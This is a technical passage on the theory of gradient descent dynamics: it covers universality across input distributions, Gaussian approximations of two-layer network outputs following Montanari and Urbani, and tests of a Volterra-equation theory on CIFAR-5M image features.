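They expect fluctuations to depend on the distribution in most problems. The third-moment effect also depends on the teacher. If the teacher's coordinates have random signs, the sum above is of order 1/d, and the drift in z vanishes as d grows. In phase retrieval, the average gradient along the teacher contains only a³b and ab³, so the third moment has no such effect. The earlier escape-time estimates should therefore hold to leading order for skewed independent inputs if the weights and teacher are spread out.

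Universality also extends to some training that reuses data. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* calculates a deterministic path for Gaussian inputs. When n is much larger than d, the same path holds for other inputs whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. However, experiments on phase retrieval from a random start, with n between d and d², suggest that the input distribution can still matter.

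### Replacing hidden-unit outputs with Gaussian functions

In the two-layer theory of Montanari and Urbani, the inputs are already Gaussian. The approximation is to replace the network's outputs with Gaussian random functions of the weights that have the same mean and covariance.

A single hidden unit with activation a² − 1 illustrates the difference. For a given input x, its output is (w·x)² − 1, so the d coordinates of x determine the output for every w. If w and w′ have length 1, the covariance between their outputs is 2(w·w′)². The Gaussian function with this covariance is w·Gw, where G is a symmetric matrix with about d²/2 independent Gaussian entries. At any fixed w, both functions have mean 0 and variance 2. But when w points along x, the unit's output is about d, while the largest value of the Gaussian function is about 2√d. For d = 100, these are about 99 and 20. The Gaussian approximation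 is therefore poor for weights closely aligned with one training example.

For given weights, the approximation gives the exact test loss, because the squared loss depends only on means and covariances. It also causes little error early in training, when the training and test losses are nearly equal and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The risk of error is greater later, when the network fits individual examples.

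Montanari and Urbani compared the approximate theory with SGD on actual two-layer networks of several widths. In one test, the labels were pure noise with standard deviation 0.6. In another, the labels depended on one direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, d = 200 and n = 0.3pd, where p is the number of hidden units. The theory's predictions followed the growth of the output weights and the fall in training loss in both tests, and they also followed the test loss in the second. Montanari and Urbani describe the match for noise labels as good qualitatively and quantitatively.

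The simulations also had finite d and used SGD instead of gradient flow, so errors from the three sources could partly cancel. Montanari and Urbani expect the separation of timescales to hold for the original networks, but the exact point at which a network can fit all its labels may differ.

### Tests on images

For linear models, we can put measured covariances directly into the Volterra equation. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* did this for about a million images of cars and planes from CIFAR-5M, a dataset that a generative model produced to imitate CIFAR-10 photographs. The model was linear regression on 6,000 random ReLU features of the 3,072 pixel values, with γ = 0.8. Multi-pass SGD used 4,000 to 40,000 images, and one more run used one-pass SGD.

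*Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* calculated the multi-pass curves from the singular values and vectors of the actual feature matrix, and estimated the covariance for the test loss from all the images. Single runs followed the predicted training and test curves at every sample size, though the paper compares them only visually and does not measure the gap. Like the earlier MNIST experiment, this comparison mainly tests how the theory treats SGD noise.

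Estimating the covariance from so many images matters because using too few can cause an error that is unrelated to the shape of the distribution. With 6,000 independent features of variance 1 and a million examples, the estimated eigenvalues still range from 0.85 to 1.16, and with fewer examples the range is much wider.

The agreement is surprising because image data have a low intrinsic dimension D. The eigenvalues that *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* reports for several data sets give:

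| Data | Number of features | Variance in the largest direction | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M cars and planes, pixels | 3,072 | 26% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 3,072 | 22% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 5,551 | 16% | 6.1 |
| MNIST, random features | 5,551 | 7% | 14 |
| 2,000 Gaussian examples | 1,930 | 0.2% | 493 |

For Gaussian inputs with D = 6.1, the term that the Volterra equation drops would slow learning in the largest direction by about 13 percent at γ = 0.8. But the squared error in that direction decays with a time constant of only D/(2γ), or about four steps. Most of the loss curve covers later steps, when the student is learning directions with much smaller eigenvalues. This may be why the curves match so well, and disagreement may be easier to find in the first few steps or in the leading directions.

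Varying contrast could also cause disagreement, since it affects the gradient noise throughout training. To check, we can compare the average of eᵢ²‖xᵢ‖² over the training examples with the product of the separate averages of eᵢ² and ‖xᵢ‖², where eᵢ is the student's error on example i. Homogenized SGD assumes that the two are equal. In the contrast example at the start of this section, without label noise, the first is 25 percent larger when we average over new inputs. If the difference is similar for the images, the Volterra equation will underestimate the gradient noise even with the correct covariance.
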